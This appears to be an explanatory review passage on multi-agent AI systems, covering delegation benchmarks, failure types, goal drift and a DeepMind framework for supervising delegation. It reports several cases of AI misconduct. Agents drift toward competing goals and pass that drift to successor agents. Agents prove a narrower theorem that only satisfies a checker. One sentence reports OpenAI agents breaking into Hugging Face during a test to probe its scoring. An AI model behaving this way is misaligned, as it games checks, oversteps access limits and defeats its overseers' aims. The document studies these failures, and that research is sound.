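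A group of agents must do better than a single agent to justify its extra cost, and the size of its advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Ruan and colleagues reported that AOrchestra answered 80% of GAIA questions correctly, compared with 49% for a single agent using the same language model. AOrchestra cost 79 cents per question, and the single agent cost 7 cents. When Feng and colleagues compared the same two designs with the same model, AOrchestra scored 76% and the single agent scored 69%. AOrchestra's result hardly changed while the single agent did far better, so much of the original gap probably came from how Ruan and colleagues had set up the single agent. On GAIA2, the single agent scored 47% and AOrchestra scored 40%.

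*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to make this comparison fairer. Eight language models attempted 166 office and research tasks, both alone and with the option of delegating to specialised sub-agents, using the same basic software and tools. The researchers judged in advance that 89 of the tasks called for delegation and 77 did not.

The last two columns of the table cover only tasks in which the model delegated, and the cost column covers only those it completed successfully. The changes in success are relative, so +29% means 1.29 times as many successes.

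| Model | Delegated when it was unnecessary | Did not delegate when it should have | Success compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 51% | +29% | 0.96 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 60% | 16% | +19% | 1.60 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 27% | +5% | 2.13 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 65% | 9% | +3% | 1.47 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57% | 17% | +2% | 2.02 times |
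| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 39% | −15% | 1.93 times |
| MiniMax M3 | 9% | 80% | −25% | 1.66 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 8% | −26% | 2.65 times |

Only Kimi K3 both succeeded more often and spent less. It may have had an advantage because Ding and colleagues built their software on Kimi Code, which comes from the same company.

Poor decisions about when to delegate explain only part of the disappointing results. Ding and colleagues also gave the DeepSeek model a recommended plan for each task. The model followed the plans closely but succeeded about as often as when it worked alone. It needed about 13% fewer steps by the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but cost more than three times as much. The researchers had written the plans to let sub-agents work in parallel and to keep bulky material away from the main agent. So when a task "called for delegation", they expected delegation to make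 it faster, but delegation did not necessarily make success more likely.

Ding and colleagues compared 1,328 pairs of runs across all eight models. The run with delegation available was better in 625 pairs and worse in 703. In 559 of the pairs, the main agent never delegated, so those differences must come from chance or from the different instructions. In the other 769, the run with delegation was better in 320 and worse in 449. Delegation helped mostly by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context or by running parts of the task at the same time. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, a sub-agent failed first and its failure carried through to the final result.

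*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group, using the same tools and similar computing budgets. Some groups had an orchestrator, and in others the agents talked directly to one another. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, groups with an orchestrator did about 81% better than a single agent. On web research, an orchestrator made almost no difference, while direct discussion improved results by about 9%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These results give designers of other separated subsystems a reason to divide work where the parts interact least.

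### Handing robots to a standing routine

An orchestrator can conserve its limited attention by giving part of a team a goal that needs no further instructions. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated city with a spreading fire. A language model directed drones and ground robots that had to find groups of people and lead them to safety before the fire reached them or the deadline passed.

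The orchestrator decided which drones would follow a search routine. The routine sent each drone from one area to the next at random, weighted so that important areas got more of the drone's time, and kept running between the orchestrator's decisions. For the remaining robots, the orchestrator wrote specific jobs and put them in order. A conventional optimisation program then assigned the jobs to ground robots to minimise the total time.

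Mendoza and colleagues also gave the orchestrator a fresh summary of the map and the robots before each decision, instead of a growing history. The summary included how long ago the team had last looked at each area. Without this information, orchestrators tended to stop monitoring once the team had covered the city, even though people and fire kept moving.

The system rescued 98% of civilians, compared with 89% for the best alternative, and processed about a sixth as much text. The robots were simulated, and they fed their observations into one constantly updated map, which would be difficult to maintain if the fire damaged the communication network.

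### Telling missing information from mistaken aims

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures found in records of agent teams at work into 14 types. The largest group came from system design and included agents ignoring their roles or not stopping when they should have. About a third came from exchanges between agents, and the rest from weak checking of results.

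Cemri and colleagues call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", but much of it is coordination loss. In one example, an agent had the information that a login required a phone number as the username but did not pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying other usernames without asking for clarification. Nothing suggests that either agent was trying to make the login fail. Other types are harder to classify. An agent that disobeys its instructions may have misunderstood them or may be pursuing a different goal, and a record of its actions often fits both explanations.

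The same ambiguity can arise in mathematics, even when a computer checks every step. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that turned a known theorem from quantum physics into a proof that the program Lean could verify. An orchestrator divided the work among specialised sub-agents, and the core of the result was about 62,000 lines long.

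In the first round, the agents assumed two mathematical conditions. Either is harmless alone, but most of the cases the theorem should cover cannot satisfy both. The theorem they proved was correct but much narrower than the one the researchers wanted. Lean accepted it because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the intended one. The agents built many later results on the same assumption, so this kind of mistake took the most work to correct.

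People found the error by reviewing a *blueprint*, a readable account of what each part of the code proves. They told the agents that the statement was wrong but not how to repair it, and the agents reorganised the proof themselves. This suggests that the agents had lacked a clear statement of what to prove. However, an agent trying only to pass Lean's checks would also have preferred the easier theorem, and it might have accepted the correction just as readily. Lu and colleagues conclude that enforcing the intended meaning was the main bottleneck in the project. Their report covers a single project with no comparison group, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

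### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent can also move away from a goal it received correctly, which researchers call *goal drift*. This is a form of divergence, because the agent's instructions still contain the right goal while its actions serve another one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents drifted from their assigned goals in a simulated stock market. Each agent received an explicit goal and then came under pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), but all the models drifted to some extent. As their context grew, they became more likely to repeat patterns from their earlier behaviour, and drift increased with this tendency.

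In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same market. Most resisted the pressure when they started the task themselves. When they instead took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, with the record of those agents' actions in their context, many continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently.

Drift can therefore pass from one agent to the next through the history they share. An orchestrator may prevent this by giving a sub-agent a short, selected context, unless that context conveys the drifted goal. The experiments used simulated settings and deliberate pressure, so they do not show how often drift occurs in ordinary work.

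In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

### Google DeepMind's framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes rules for deciding what an agent may delegate and how closely to supervise it. The paper treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It lists many task features that should affect the delegation, and two of them matter especially for oversight.

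*Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. If automatic tests can check code, the delegator does not have to trust the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it needs either an agent with a strong record or expensive supervision. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. If an agent fails at a reversible job, such as drafting an email, the system can give the job to another agent. If the job is irreversible and important, the framework requires the system to stop or call a person.

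Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent should keep dividing the task until each part can be checked. This would catch many of the failures that sub-agents pass on, but it does not ensure that the combined parts achieve what the user wanted. The quantum physics project used formal proof, which is about as verifiable as work can be, and still proved the wrong theorem at first. Someone also has to check the specification against the original purpose, and dividing a task more finely creates more specifications to check.

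The framework also limits permissions at each hand-over. A sub-agent should receive only the permissions it needs for its part of the task, and in high-stakes work it should keep them only while that part lasts, much like the expiring authority described earlier.

#### Long chains and the zone of indifference

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations. It refers to the range of instructions that people follow without critical thought once they accept the authority of the person giving them. For current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions largely set this range. A system usually complies with a request that breaks none of its firm rules.

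A wide zone of indifference, meaning that an agent follows a broad range of orders without question, becomes more dangerous as chains of delegation grow. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misreading by B can reach C as a clear and apparently harmless order. If each hand-over has a 5% chance of dropping an important condition, the chance that the condition survives ten hand-overs is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each agent compared its instructions with the original request and caught half of the omissions, the chance would rise to about 78%.

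When agent A assigns a task to agent B, and B assigns part of it to agent C, A often cannot supervise C directly. In the framework, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A checks that B is competent to check it. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority.

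#### When a sub-agent should question an instruction

Under the framework, agents should question an instruction that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, either by challenging the sender or by asking for a person's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to be reluctant to do this because training has made them inclined to agree and follow instructions.

Questions also take up other people's time. If an instruction has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on a wrong one does harm *L*, and asking costs *c*, then a simple rule is to ask when

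*pL* > *c*

Suppose an instruction has a 5% chance of being wrong and a question takes two minutes of someone's time. A wrongly drafted email might waste five minutes, so the expected loss is 15 seconds, which is less than the question would take, and the agent should go ahead. Wrongly deleting a day's work might waste eight hours, for an expected loss of 24 minutes, so the agent should ask first. This rule works only if the agent can estimate the chance that the instruction is wrong, and an agent that no longer knows the purpose of its task may not realise that anything is missing. Too many questions can also make people approve requests without reading them, which Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They therefore want agents to interrupt more often when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and less often in routine work.

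In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework based largely on research about human organisations, without testing it experimentally. Experiments on other systems test some of its ideas indirectly. POrchestra's results support letting sub-agents challenge a hand-over, at least when a task's circumstances change. MS-Eval supports the framework's advice that agents should do simple tasks themselves, since unnecessary delegation raised costs in 124 of its cases without improving the result. Both studies used a single orchestrator with sub-agents directly below it, so they provide little evidence about long chains of delegation, or about the markets and reputation scores that the framework would use to match agents with tasks.
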